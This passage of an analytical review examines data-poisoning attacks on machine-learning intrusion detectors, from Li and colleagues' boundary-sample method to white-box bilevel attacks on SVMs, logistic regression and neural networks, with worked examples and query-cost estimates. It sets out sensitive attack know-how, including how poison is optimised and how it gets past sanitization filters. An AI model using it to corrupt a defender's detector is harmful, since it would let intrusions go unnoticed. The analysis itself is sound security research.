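The nearest-mean classifier's threshold passes 6.5 in the sixteenth round, and the classifier begins to miss malicious records that it used to catch. The attacker needs multiple rounds to achieve this. Injecting all 320 records at 5 in a single round would raise the threshold only to 6.14. Even an unlimited number of records at 5 could not raise it to 6.5, because the mean of the normal class would stay below 5 and the threshold below (5 + 8)/2. By the sixteenth round, however, the injected records outnumber all 200 honest records.

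The maximum-margin classifier's threshold moves much faster at first and then stalls. Each round halves its distance to the lowest malicious record, so it approaches 6.5 but never reaches it. As long as the malicious records stay in the training set, this learner detects all of them, however many rounds are run. New attacks at 6.3 would get through after five rounds, but a test on traffic like the original data would show no fall in the detection rate.

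Self-labelled poison can't make an exact error minimiser worse, whether in one round or over many. The minimiser's total number of training mistakes never rises from one round to the next, so no later model makes more mistakes on the honest records than the first one did.

### The unproved claim about placement

Li and colleagues assert that samples next to the boundary are the best choice. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) proves something similar for a simpler detector, which computes the mean c of its training records and flags anything further than r from it. The attacker knows the detector and its training data, can only add records, and wants the detector to accept a particular malicious point A. Every injected record has to fall within r of the mean, so it can be written as c + b, where b has length at most r. Once the detector accepts the record, the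 mean moves by b divided by the number of records. The mean moves furthest towards A when b points straight at A and has length r. The best sample is therefore on the boundary, where the line from c to A crosses it.

This only partly supports the 2018 claim, because direction matters as much as distance. Samples spread evenly around the sphere would all meet Li and colleagues' definition of a useful sample, but the mean would not move. Edge pattern detection tends to produce this kind of spread, because it sends points outwards on every side and the attacker has no particular A to aim at.

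The proof also depends on how the detector updates itself. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* considers a version that keeps a fixed number of records and replaces the stored record nearest to each new one. The attacker gains most from a new record that lies as far as possible in the direction of A while still being nearest to the record it replaces. The best position is at a corner of the region closer to the replaced record than to any other, and this corner can lie inside the sphere, away from the boundary. Both versions of the detector can have the same mean and radius, and so give identical answers to every query, but the best sample for one may not be the best for the other.

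## The case for designing poison against a particular learner

An attacker who knows which version of the centroid detector is running can work out the best poison sample for it instead of guessing. In white-box poisoning, the attacker uses this kind of knowledge to frame the attack on the learner as an optimisation problem and solve for the records that do the most damage.

### The bilevel problem

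The attacker chooses a set of poison records D_p. The defender trains on the honest records D_tr and the poison together, and the attacker wants the resulting model to do badly on some clean data V:

maximise L(V; θ̂) over D_p, where θ̂ = argmin_θ L(D_tr ∪ D_p; θ).

L(S; θ) is the loss on data S of a model with parameters θ. The defender's training is the inner problem and the attacker's choice of records is the outer one. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The attacker can choose V to suit the goal. An attacker who only wants intrusions to go unnoticed would fill V with malicious records. An attacker cannot specify this kind of goal with Li and colleagues' boundary samples.

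The poison affects the attacker's objective only through θ̂, so scoring even one candidate set of records means training a model on it. The objective can also be flat over a wide range of poison positions, as the one-feature example shows. It has 100 normal records with a mean of 2 and a maximum of 3.5, and 100 malicious ones with a mean of 8 and a minimum of 6.5. If the attacker adds 20 records at a position x, all labelled normal, and the defender uses the nearest-mean classifier, the threshold is 4.83 + x/12. For any x between −16 and 20, the threshold stays between 3.5 and 6.5, so the classifier makes no mistakes on the honest data. Below −16 the classifier starts to flag normal traffic, and above 20 it starts to miss malicious traffic.

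The error rate is therefore flat over a wide range, and an attacker inside that range can't tell from it which way to move. For this reason attackers usually maximise a smoother loss, such as the hinge loss, which starts rising as the threshold approaches either class. But the smoother loss still has two separate hills. An attacker who starts at x = −10 will probably climb a different hill from one who starts at x = 10, and neither would know whether the other hill was higher.

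To climb at all, the attacker has to know how θ̂ responds when a poison record moves. At θ̂ the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the record moves slightly, θ̂ must shift by just enough to make the gradient zero again, which gives

∂θ̂/∂x = −H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ(θ̂; x, y)/∂θ∂x,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The nearest-mean classifier is simple enough to check by hand. The mean μ of the normal class minimises ½ Σ(xᵢ − μ)². With 100 honest normal records and one poison record, H is 101 and the mixed derivative is −1, so μ moves by 1/101 for each unit that the poison record moves, and the threshold by half of that. This slope is the same everywhere, so the attacker should push the record as far out as the feature allows.

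For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, and much of the research since has been about avoiding it. One method runs only a few steps of the defender's training and differentiates through those, instead of solving the inner problem. Zhao and colleagues call this back-gradient descent and date its first use on neural networks to 2017.

### One record against a support vector machine

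In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov found the corresponding derivative for SVMs. The formula above doesn't apply directly because the hinge loss has no derivative at its corner.

A linear SVM's weights are a weighted sum of its training records, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and training sets each αᵢ between 0 and a cap C. A record well on the correct side of the boundary gets 0 and has no influence. A record exactly on the edge of the margin usually gets a value between 0 and C, and a record inside the margin or on the wrong side gets C. When the poison record moves slightly, the records on the edge must stay there, and the products αᵢyᵢ must still add up to zero. Both conditions are linear equations in the changes to the αᵢ and to the boundary's offset, so the attacker can solve them and calculate how the loss on V changes.

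The solution holds only while no record moves from one of the three groups to another. Biggio and colleagues therefore move the poison record in very small steps and update the SVM after each one. They start by copying a record from the class they want to attack and flipping its label. If the copy starts too close to the class whose label it now carries, the attack can fail, because the copy may end up with an α of 0, which makes the slope zero too.

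In a first experiment they drew 25 training points per class around the centres (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), and confined the poison point to a square running from −4 to 4 on each axis. Against a linear SVM, the point moved outwards until it hit a corner of the square. This fits the formula for w, in which a mislabelled record with α at its cap contributes C times its own position, so its pull grows with distance. With a radial kernel, under which a record's influence fades with distance, the search reached a peak without needing such a limit. The best place for the poison therefore differs even between two SVMs that differ only in their kernel, and for the linear one it is far from the decision boundary.

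The second experiment used the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Each SVM learned from 100 training images to tell two digits apart. In the runs shown, a single poison image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The 2–5% error already includes the effect of adding the image with its flipped label, so the rise comes from optimising the image's position.

Adding one poison record to 100 honest ones can make a learner that exactly minimises training error misclassify at most one more honest record. The SVM did much worse, perhaps partly because it minimises the hinge loss and partly because it had only 100 images to fix a boundary in 784 dimensions. Lu and colleagues later tested the second explanation by enlarging the training set while keeping the poison at 3% of it, and the attack became less effective. The 2012 figures should therefore not be applied to a detector trained on thousands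 of records.

### Attacks that start from the bad model

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, assume a defender who filters out the most unusual-looking 5% of each class and then trains a linear SVM on the rest. The attacker knows the training data, the training procedure and even the test data, and can add 3% to the training set, with any labels. They write the filters into the bilevel problem as constraints, which limits the search to points likely to pass a filter, and solve the problem in three ways.

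The influence attack performs gradient ascent using the formula with H⁻¹, and after each step it moves every poison record back to the nearest permitted position. It is slow and can get stuck at a poor local maximum.

The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, removes the inner problem by fixing its answer in advance. The attacker first chooses a bad model, with parameters θ_d, that the defender should end up with. Training will produce θ_d if the gradients of the honest and the poison records cancel there:

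Σ ∇ℓ(θ_d; x, y) over D_tr + Σ ∇ℓ(θ_d; x, y) over D_p = 0

The equation leaves out the penalty on large weights. Its first sum is now a constant, so the attacker can look for poison that satisfies the equation without retraining anything. The attacker needs a bad model that a small amount of poison can produce. To find candidates, Koh and colleagues take test records that the clean model already fits badly, flip their labels, and train on them together with the clean data. Flipping these labels contradicts the clean model less than flipping others would, so the resulting model should make more mistakes on the test data without fitting the clean training data much worse.

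The min-max attack replaces the loss on V with the loss on the combined training set. The attacker then maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises, and can keep adding whichever permitted record has the highest loss under the current model. Without further restriction, this tends to pick records that no reasonable model can fit, so training fits the honest data and leaves these records with a high loss. Koh and colleagues therefore allow only records that have a low loss under the chosen bad model. Poison that reaches the e/(1 − e) bound has to meet a similar condition.

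On Enron, a dataset of genuine and spam emails, the influence attack took 286 minutes to reach an error of 17%, while the KKT attack took 27 seconds. The min-max attack took 28 minutes to process its first candidate model, which gave an error of 23%. At their strongest, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. With the same 3% of poison, an exact error minimiser would lose about three percentage points of accuracy, whereas these SVMs lost 21 and 17. This is good evidence that practical learners can lose far more accuracy than the bound when the poison fits the learner. They may not always do so, since the attacks were less effective on two other datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of dogs and fish. Enron is also unusually vulnerable, with more features (5,116) than training emails (4,137).

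Koh and colleagues also prove that an attacker of a two-class linear SVM or logistic regression needs only two distinct poison records, one per class, each repeated as often as necessary. Two suitably weighted points can produce any model that a larger set of poison can, provided that the permitted positions for each class form a convex set that stays fixed. The proof does not cover more flexible models. Li and colleagues' batch version is designed to find many different starting points along the boundary, but an attack on linear SVMs or logistic regression does not need that variety. Repeating a record also makes it look less isolated to a filter that measures distances between neighbours.

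### Neural networks

Researchers developed these attacks on models with a convex loss. In 2022, Lu and colleagues showed that the attacks are weak against neural networks and proposed a stronger one, total gradient descent ascent. It uses the same slope as the influence attack but computes it with an iterative method that needs only products of H with vectors, not H⁻¹. It also trains a second network to turn clean images into poison, so that one update changes thousands of images together rather than one at a time. Each poison image keeps the label of the clean image it came from.

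They ran it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The poison was 3% the size of the training set. The table gives clean accuracy in percent and the percentage points lost to each attack.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | Back-gradient | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
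| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | too slow to run | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | too slow to run | 5.54 |

The column for flipped labels matters most for data drifting, because an attacker can flip labels with only the training data and no knowledge of the learner. Label flipping did about half as much damage as the best attack on logistic regression and almost none to the networks. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the two MNIST networks lost only about a tenth of a point. A flexible network can probably memorise mislabelled images without changing its answers elsewhere. But label flipping is a crude way to distort a training set, and other attacks on the data alone might not fail as badly.

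The white-box attack did better, but its effect was still modest. On MNIST, it lowered every model's accuracy by less than three points. On the convolutional MNIST network, it took 75 hours, compared with 2,153 for the back-gradient attack. Lu and colleagues wanted an accuracy drop far larger than the share of poison in the training data, but didn't get one.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) surpassed these results in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* by differentiating through the whole training run. To keep memory use manageable, they saved the model's state at a few points and reran the stretches in between as needed. Ordinary training routines gave useless or infinite gradients, so they designed the poison on a modified routine whose outcome changes more smoothly with the data. Altering 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%, cut accuracy from 92% to 78%,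 below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data.

In one test by Engstrom and colleagues, the attacker did not know the exact training routine. The same poisoned images still lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard routine, so the attack weakened but kept most of its strength. Their attacker is more powerful than the one in Lu and colleagues, because it replaces clean images instead of adding to them and can also change labels. For a comparison on equal terms, Engstrom and colleagues ran Gradient Cancelling, a 2023 attack by the same three researchers as the 2022 one. Like the KKT attack, it chooses a bad model first and then looks for poison that leads there. It lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Its designers had reported a larger drop, which Engstrom and colleagues attributed to poison images with impossible pixel values. Neural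 networks therefore seemed resistant to general poisoning partly because earlier attacks used weak optimisers.

### How close these attacks come to the worst case

A white-box attack gives an upper bound on the damage only if the attacker solves the bilevel problem exactly, and in practice nobody does except on very small examples. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) looked for the true optimum against logistic regression, one of the simplest learners. With a penalty on large weights, logistic regression has exactly one best model for any training set, so they could replace the inner problem with the equation that defines that model. They then rearranged the problem so that only products of two bounded variables kept it from being convex. A general solver still had difficulty proving any attack optimal within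 an hour, but the new form gave much tighter bounds on how much better an attack could be.

To measure the damage, the experiments used a local search from five random starts, repeated on five splits of each of eight datasets. With 5% poison, accuracy fell by 26 points on a spam dataset, 13 on a dataset of banknotes and 1.4 on one of breast cancer biopsies. With more poison, the drop on the banknotes reached 29 points. The learner and the penalty were the same throughout, so a defender can't tell how bad an attack could be from knowing the learner alone.

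The figures in this literature are therefore lower limits on what a fully informed attacker could do. The jump on CIFAR-10 between 2022 and 2025 shows how misleading it can be to treat them as upper limits. The area is still active, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses Lu and colleagues' problem to test a newer solver. According to *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), the computational difficulty has made heuristic attacks appealing. Li and colleagues' method is a heuristic, and its low computational demand is an argument for it even when the attacker knows the learner.

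### Why a defender should assume that the learner is known

Most attackers lack the knowledge these attacks require. The usual reply is Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov apply it to learning by requiring the defender to assume that the attacker knows which algorithm is running and how it works. They add that attackers can use machine learning to reverse engineer a deployed classifier.

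They concede that the training data and the trained model may be harder to get, but think this does little to protect an anomaly detector. Such a detector learns from ordinary traffic, so an attacker who listens in on the same application will record much the same traffic and can train much the same model. Their analysis therefore assumes throughout that the attacker knows the model exactly.

Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments can't guarantee security, because security concerns what could happen rather than what happens on average. A guarantee needs a theoretical analysis, which has to specify an attack and a learner to be useful. Koh and colleagues warn that a defence tested only against basic attacks may give a false sense of security, since a more determined attacker might break it.

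The argument is convincing as advice to defenders. If a detector withstands only attackers who don't know that it is a naive Bayes classifier, one leaked document can undo its protection. But the argument doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who ask what an outsider should do when the learner really is unknown. Under the principle, a defender assumes that the attacker knows the learner, even though a particular attacker may not. If a white-box attack that requires the exact model and the test data raises the error to 24%, a defender learns that such damage is possible but very little about how likely it is.

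### The one-feature example with the learner known

Suppose the attacker in the one-feature example now knows the learner and chooses the labels, as in Biggio and colleagues and in Koh and colleagues. Every injected record in the table is labeled normal. The first row shows records just below the current boundary, for comparison.

| Injected records | Nearest-mean threshold | Maximum-margin threshold |
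|---|---|---|
| 20 at 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| 1 at 6.4 | 5.02 | 6.45 |
| 20 at 6.4 | 5.37 | 6.45 |
| 20 at 10 | 5.67 | no solution |
| 60 at 10 | 6.50 | no solution |

Adding 20 records at 10 raises the nearest-mean classifier's normal mean to 400/120, or 3.33, and its threshold to (3.33 + 8)/2, or about 5.67. The threshold shifts by 0.67, compared with 0.25 for boundary samples. The attacker can also work backwards from a chosen model, as in the KKT attack. Moving the threshold to 6.5, where the malicious records begin, requires a normal mean of 5. Sixty records at 10 achieve this in one round, as do 20 records at 20 if the feature can go that high. The chronic attack, with labels from the current model, needed 320 records and sixteen rounds to reach the same threshold.

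The maximum-margin classifier requires different poison. One record at 6.4 becomes the highest normal record and moves the threshold to 6.45. The chronic attack took five rounds to move it that far. By placing the record closer to 6.5, the attacker can bring the threshold as close to 6.5 as they like, and adding more records doesn't help. A normal record at 10 would lie among the malicious ones, so no threshold would separate the classes. A practical SVM would tolerate some mistakes, with a penalty set by C, and the result would depend on C.

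An attack is weaker if the attacker mistakes one of the two learners for the other. The single record that has almost the largest possible effect on the maximum-margin classifier moves the nearest-mean threshold by only 0.02.

Only part of the gain over boundary samples comes from knowing the learner, though. Twenty records at 6.4 beat twenty at 5 against both classifiers, so an attacker who chose the labels would prefer the records at 6.4 without knowing which classifier was running. Boundary samples are a poor choice here mainly because the attacker controls the labels. Knowing the learner improves the attack further, from 5.37 to 5.67 in one case and from twenty records to one in the other. Comparisons between white-box attacks and data drifting usually change both assumptions at once, so some of the gain attributed to knowing the learner comes from label control.

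Boundary placement is therefore not the best choice in general. Biggio and colleagues say an important practical limitation of their own attack is that it requires control over the labels, which a spam filter, for example, takes from its users. Under self-labelling, the bilevel problem gains the constraint that each poison record must carry the label the current model gives it. Among the records this model labels normal, Li and colleagues' rule then picks the best position against both classifiers.

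An attacker must know the learner to find the one remaining exception. Records just past the boundary backfire, but a record above 8, the mean of the malicious class, pulls that mean up. Twenty records at 20, which the current model correctly labels malicious, raise the malicious mean to 10 and the nearest-mean threshold to 6, far more than boundary samples do. (Boundary samples would be equally effective if the malicious records were at 11.) The records at 20 have no effect on the maximum-margin classifier. The attack also requires a defender who retrains on records that the model has flagged. The centroid detector that Kloft and Laskov study updates only on records it has accepted, so the attacker can use only records on the normal side of the boundary.

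## Whether one method harms every kind of classifier

In the one-feature example, boundary samples moved both classifiers in the same direction but by very different amounts. Li and colleagues tested boundary samples on six classifiers with network data and concluded that the method works on any learner. Their experiments are the main evidence that attacking the data works when the learner is unknown. All six classifiers got much worse, but it is unclear how much poison this took, and four of the six are versions of the same learner.

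### The experiments

The six classifiers are Gaussian naive Bayes (which fits a bell curve to each feature in each class), logistic regression, and four SVMs, with linear, polynomial, radial and sigmoid kernels. The attack uses the target's labels to search for samples, so each classifier received a separate set of poison samples. The experiments therefore test one method on six classifiers, but they don't test whether a single set of poison samples would harm them all.

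Li and colleagues began with 100 synthetic points in two interlocking crescents and ran the attack for five rounds. With every classifier they tested, the boundary moved towards the middle of the malicious points.

They then tested the attack on three public datasets: KDDCUP99, its revised version NSL-KDD, and Kyoto 2006+, which holds traffic recorded at Kyoto University. For each of the first two, they drew 6,472 training records and 6,820 evaluation records from the same file, with 2,000 normal records in each sample. They also scored the models on the official test files. From Kyoto 2006+ they took 13,292 records, all from five days in August 2009. They ran the attack ten times, each for 15 rounds with a poisoning ratio η of 0.07. The table gives accuracy on the evaluation records, in percent, and the percentage points lost after 15 rounds.

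| Classifier | KDDCUP99, before | KDDCUP99, after | Lost on KDDCUP99 | Lost on NSL-KDD | Lost on Kyoto 2006+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 92.56 | 36.77 | 55.79 | 27.37 | 38.40 |
| SVM, polynomial | 92.85 | 39.86 | 52.99 | 50.16 | 51.84 |
| SVM, sigmoid | 96.44 | 70.13 | 26.31 | 43.01 | 49.40 |
| SVM, linear | 98.09 | 72.78 | 25.31 | 27.03 | 45.14 |
| SVM, radial | 98.10 | 74.61 | 23.49 | 35.19 | 44.59 |
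| Logistic regression | 97.94 | 81.18 | 16.76 | 12.12 | 44.12 |

Every classifier lost at least 12 points on every dataset. The official test files also show large losses. On KDDCUP99's, naive Bayes fell from 87.57% to 24.70% and logistic regression from 91.68% to 70.89%. But the classifiers' ranking by points lost changes between datasets. Naive Bayes lost the most on KDDCUP99 and the least on Kyoto 2006+, while logistic regression held up fairly well on the two related datasets and lost 44 points on the third. This table therefore doesn't identify a safe learner for a defender or let an attacker predict the damage from the type of learner alone.

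Logistic regression on NSL-KDD is the one exception to the steady decline. Its accuracy rose from 85.36% to 88.22% over the first five rounds, then fell to 80.51% by the tenth. Li and colleagues don't comment on this. The clean model may have raised many false alarms because its boundary was too far into normal traffic, in which case pushing the boundary towards malicious traffic should help. On the official test file, the same model's accuracy fell from 77.33% to 70.49% over the first five rounds, so the improvement did not extend to less familiar traffic.

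### A comparison with two simple baselines

Li and colleagues also attacked FMIFS-LSSVM-IDS, a published detector that they consider state of the art. It selects the most informative features, then trains a least-squares SVM, a variant that penalises squared errors. They compared their method with two baselines, BASIC and RANDOM. BASIC adds duplicates of randomly chosen normal records from the training set. RANDOM generates records with random features, keeps those the detector labels normal, and adds them along with some ordinary normal records. Their boundary samples lowered the detection rate more than either baseline on all three datasets.

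Adding any record with a normal label makes normal traffic look more common, which alone can make some learners classify more records as normal. BASIC is a useful control because it also changes the class counts, so the extra damage from boundary samples must come from something else. RANDOM uses the detector's labels just as Li and colleagues' method does but is less effective, which is evidence that placement near the boundary helps. Li and colleagues report the baselines only for this one detector, so their results for the six classifiers don't separate the effect of placement from the effect of the class counts.

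Both baselines are also very weak, because neither optimises anything. Li and colleagues ran no white-box attack on the same data, so their results can't show how much less damage an attacker does by using boundary samples instead of poison designed for the learner.

### How close the classifiers came to the floor

The attack harmed all six classifiers on the KDDCUP99 sample, but it almost disabled two of them, naive Bayes and the polynomial SVM. Their accuracy fell close to 29.3%, the score of a model that calls every record normal and so gets only the 2,000 normal evaluation records right. If the poisoned naive Bayes classifier raised no false alarms, its accuracy of 36.77% means that it caught only about 11% of the malicious records. On the same assumption, the polynomial SVM caught 15%, the other three SVMs between 58% and 64%, and logistic regression 73%. With false alarms, the same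 accuracy would imply a higher detection rate.

On Kyoto 2006+ the floor may also make the classifiers look more alike than they were. The polynomial SVM scored exactly 41.31% after both ten and fifteen rounds. It had probably stopped flagging anything, in which case 41.31% is the share of normal records in the sample. The six classifiers' scores were spread over 40 points after ten rounds, but after fifteen they all lay within 16 points of 41.31%. Once a classifier misses nearly every attack, more poison can hardly lower its score, while the other classifiers' scores can still fall toward it.

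The floor is this low because 71% of the evaluation records are malicious. As *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019) points out, real traffic contains more normal behaviour than attacks. In such traffic, the same fall in detection would reduce accuracy far less, so an operator should not expect losses like those in the table.

### How much poison the attack used

Li and colleagues don't specify whether the seemingly small poisoning ratio of 0.07 limits the whole attack or each of the 15 rounds. They also define it first as a share of all training samples and later as the ratio of adversarial samples to "normal training data", which could mean either the clean records or only those labelled normal.

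The final share of poison depends heavily on how the 7% limit is applied. If the limit is 7% of the original training set for the whole attack, the attacker injects 453 records, which make up 6.5% of the final set. If it is 7% of the current set in every round, the set grows by a factor of 1.07 each time. After 15 rounds it is 1.07¹⁵, or about 2.76, times its original size. The attacker has then injected 11,384 records alongside 6,472 honest ones, so 64% of the data is poison.

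The table compares the possible readings with the earlier bound of e/(1 − e) for an exact error minimiser, where e is the injected share. In the rows that count only normal records, injected samples count as normal in later rounds.

| Reading of 0.07 | Records injected | Share of final set | Most an exact error minimiser can lose | Classifiers that lost more on KDDCUP99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attack, of normal records | 140 | 2.1% | 2.2 points | All six |
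| Whole attack, of all records | 453 | 6.5% | 7.0 points | All six |
| Each round, of normal records | 3,518 | 35.2% | 54.4 points | Naive Bayes, barely |
| Each round, of all records | 11,384 | 63.8% | No limit | None |

If the ratio covers the whole attack, the result is remarkable. All 18 losses (six classifiers on three datasets) exceed seven points, and the largest is about 56. An attacker who supplied one record in fifteen would have nearly disabled a naive Bayes detector without choosing any labels. If the ratio applies to each round, the attacker supplied almost two thirds of the training data, and it is much less surprising that the detectors got worse.

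The second reading seems more likely. Li and colleagues let their attacker inject samples every time the system retrains, and each round of their procedure starts from the enlarged training set. The damage also keeps growing up to the fifteenth round, as expected if the poison accumulates. But a smaller total amount of poison spread over 15 rounds could produce the same growth, so the pattern isn't conclusive.

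The answer also affects any comparison with white-box attacks. Koh and colleagues made linear SVMs lose 17 and 21 points with 3% poison. They used text data and chose the poison's labels. The linear SVM here lost 25 points on KDDCUP99. Boundary samples would be nearly as efficient per record as an attack made with full knowledge of the learner if the poison was 6.5%, but far less efficient if it was 64%. This comparison is rough because the data differ.

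On the per-round reading, the change in class counts becomes a serious alternative explanation. Normal records would grow from 31% of the training set to 75%. Naive Bayes usually weights each class by its share of the training set, so this change alone would raise the odds it assigns to a record being normal about sevenfold.

The high shares also depend on an artificial design, in which Li and colleagues add only the attacker's samples to the original training set. In a real network, new honest traffic would arrive between rounds and dilute the poison. The researchers also add the samples directly as rows of numbers, without sending any traffic that would produce those rows.

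### Why these six learners gave way

Self-labelled poison, whatever its share of the training data, cannot make a learner that exactly minimises training error do worse on the honest training records. The evaluation records come from the same file, so such a learner should have scored about as well at the end as at the start, apart from sampling error, but none of the six classifiers did.

The damage must therefore come from how these particular learners fit their data. Naive Bayes estimates averages and spreads, which every injected record changes a little, while logistic regression and SVMs weigh records by their distance from the boundary. This weakens the general argument for data drifting, because a learner that minimises training error exactly would resist this attack, even though no learner fits its training set better. The six classifiers share a weakness that other learners may not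 have.

Li and colleagues tested no neural network, decision tree or nearest-neighbour classifier, although they name the first two among the techniques used in intrusion detection. The omission of trees is interesting because a tree usually chooses a threshold by counting the labels on each side, so a record's distance from the threshold makes no difference.

Studies of cruder poisoning attacks suggest that the choice of learner matters considerably. In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues flipped the labels of randomly chosen records in four security datasets and trained several learners on them. Flipping 15% of the labels in one network traffic dataset lowered the accuracy of a decision tree by 15% and that of a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, by only 8.5%. The random forest was the most resilient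 learner overall.

Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared four kinds of poison on three datasets of traffic from connected devices. Flipped labels did the most harm, cutting accuracy by up to 40%. Random forests and gradient boosting, another method that combines many trees, were more robust than logistic regression and a deep neural network. Made-up outliers did less harm and left every model except logistic regression largely stable. By contrast, *Outlier Oriented Poisoning Attack* found a severe effect on a small dataset of iris flowers, where 15% poison cut the accuracy of Gaussian naive Bayes by 56%, more than for any other learner. Naive Bayes lost a similar amount on KDDCUP99.

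These results don't show how boundary samples would affect a random forest or a neural network. Label flipping can put wrong labels deep inside malicious traffic, which Li and colleagues' attacker cannot do. The findings on neural networks also conflict. Lu and colleagues found that flipped labels barely affected networks trained on images, whereas the network in Wulnye and colleagues' study was among the worst affected. Still, no attack in these studies harmed every learner to a similar degree, and the 2018 experiments didn't include the kind of learner that was harmed least.

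### The datasets

KDDCUP99 and NSL-KDD were common choices in 2018. According to *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024), 66% of 39 studies of learned intrusion detectors from 2017 to 2020 used one or the other. Both derive from traffic that a US defence research programme simulated in 1998. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 datasets, reports that researchers no longer recommend this family for benchmarking because of its age, doubtful realism and labelling problems, though many recent studies still use it. Published results on KDDCUP99 also conflict, according to *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set* by Engen, Vincent and Phalp.

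*A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, by Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, is the best-known analysis of the data set's faults. They found that 78% of the training records were duplicates, including 93% of the attack records. They also trained seven common learners three times each on different samples, and all 21 models labelled 98% of the training file correctly. A clean accuracy of 98%, which three of the six classifiers in the 2018 experiments reached, is therefore unremarkable on this data.

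Duplicates can also exaggerate the effect of an attack. If hundreds of evaluation records are identical, moving the boundary slightly past that point changes all their predicted labels at once. Tavallaee and colleagues saw a similar effect in an SVM that scored only 65% on the official test file, largely because it misclassified one very common record. Its accuracy improved when that record appeared only once. In the 2018 experiments, the polynomial SVM lost 39 points on KDDCUP99 between the tenth and fifteenth rounds. A few frequent records could account for much of this loss, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the same classifier lost 33 points over the same rounds on NSL-KDD, which has no duplicates.

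Tavallaee and colleagues created NSL-KDD to correct these problems. They removed the repeated records and kept a larger share of the records that many of their 21 models had mislabelled. This helps explain why the unpoisoned classifiers in Li and colleagues scored only 76% to 78% on NSL-KDD's official test file. But NSL-KDD is still simulated traffic from the same source as KDDCUP99, so similar results on the two datasets are weaker confirmation than similar results on independent datasets would be.

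Kyoto 2006+ is independent of both and contains real traffic, but its labels are a problem. Most of the traffic comes from honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attackers. *ASNM Datasets* (2019) explains that Kyoto's creators labeled everything the honeypots received as an attack and everything at one ordinary mail and name server as normal. A classifier can therefore do well by learning to tell a mail server's traffic from a decoy's, which is a different task from finding an intruder among the users of a busy network. Normal traffic from a single server is also likely to be much more uniform than an office's, which may affect how far the boundary can move before it reaches real records.

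The boundary moved in the direction Li and colleagues describe on synthetic points, simulated traffic and real traffic, so these faults give no reason to doubt that direction. But they make the size of the losses a poor guide to how much a detector in use today would lose.

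## What the attacker must know and what ignorance costs

The "black-box" attacker in Li and colleagues' paper lacks only the learner's type and parameters. Their pseudocode lists the target model as an input because the search for boundary samples uses the model's labels at every step. An attacker with those labels and all the training data could also try to imitate the learner, which might do more damage.

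### What it costs to ask the detector

The attacker needs one query for each label. In the one-feature example, one search found four boundary samples in twelve queries. At that rate, an attacker who wants 453 samples (7% of the 6,472 training records) needs about 1,360 queries. The true number is probably higher, because many searches never reach the boundary. The batch version draws enough subsets to cover the 2,000 normal records once. If half of the drawn records pass the edge test and each search takes twelve queries, the attacker makes 12,000 queries in the first round.

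Many of these queries set off alarms, because the search finds the boundary by crossing it. Four of the twelve points in the example are on the malicious side, so the search sets off one alarm for every sample gained. Alarms did no harm in Li and colleagues' experiments, which ran on stored datasets, but on a live network each query is traffic that the detector inspects. An outsider also learns how the detector classified a query only if the system reacts visibly, for instance by blocking the connection.

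The queries can even undo the attack. If the defender retrains on everything the detector has labelled, the attacker's probes enter the training set along with the poison. The search in the example ends with a normal record at 4.98 and a malicious one at 5.02. The maximum-margin classifier puts its new threshold halfway between them, at 5.00, where it started. Without the malicious probes, the threshold would have risen to 5.74. The attacker can avoid this by querying a separate copy of the detector, and the problem does not arise if the defender discards flagged traffic.

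*FMSA* (2023) describes a method for copying the model inside a network intrusion detector. It treats the limit on queries as a main obstacle, since the detector may notice unusual queries. The method needs only a few example records per class, and its clone reached 90.1% similarity to the target. The clone is meant for planning evasion, and that figure may be a poor guide for a poisoner. Most test records probably lie far from the decision boundary, where any reasonable model gives the same answer, but a poisoner uses samples near the boundary, where a clone and its target are most likely to disagree. The clone also learns from the target's probability for each class, whereas the attacker in Li and colleagues sees only a label.

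Later in 2018, the same group (Li, Zhao, Liu and others) published *Poisoning Machine Learning Based Wireless IDSs via Stealing Learning Model*, whose title indicates that the attack relies on a stolen model. *VulnerGAN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also copies an unknown model, using model extraction against a black-box detector that keeps learning from new traffic. It computes poison from the model's weak points to create a backdoor for specific attack traffic.

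### When the surrogate is wrong

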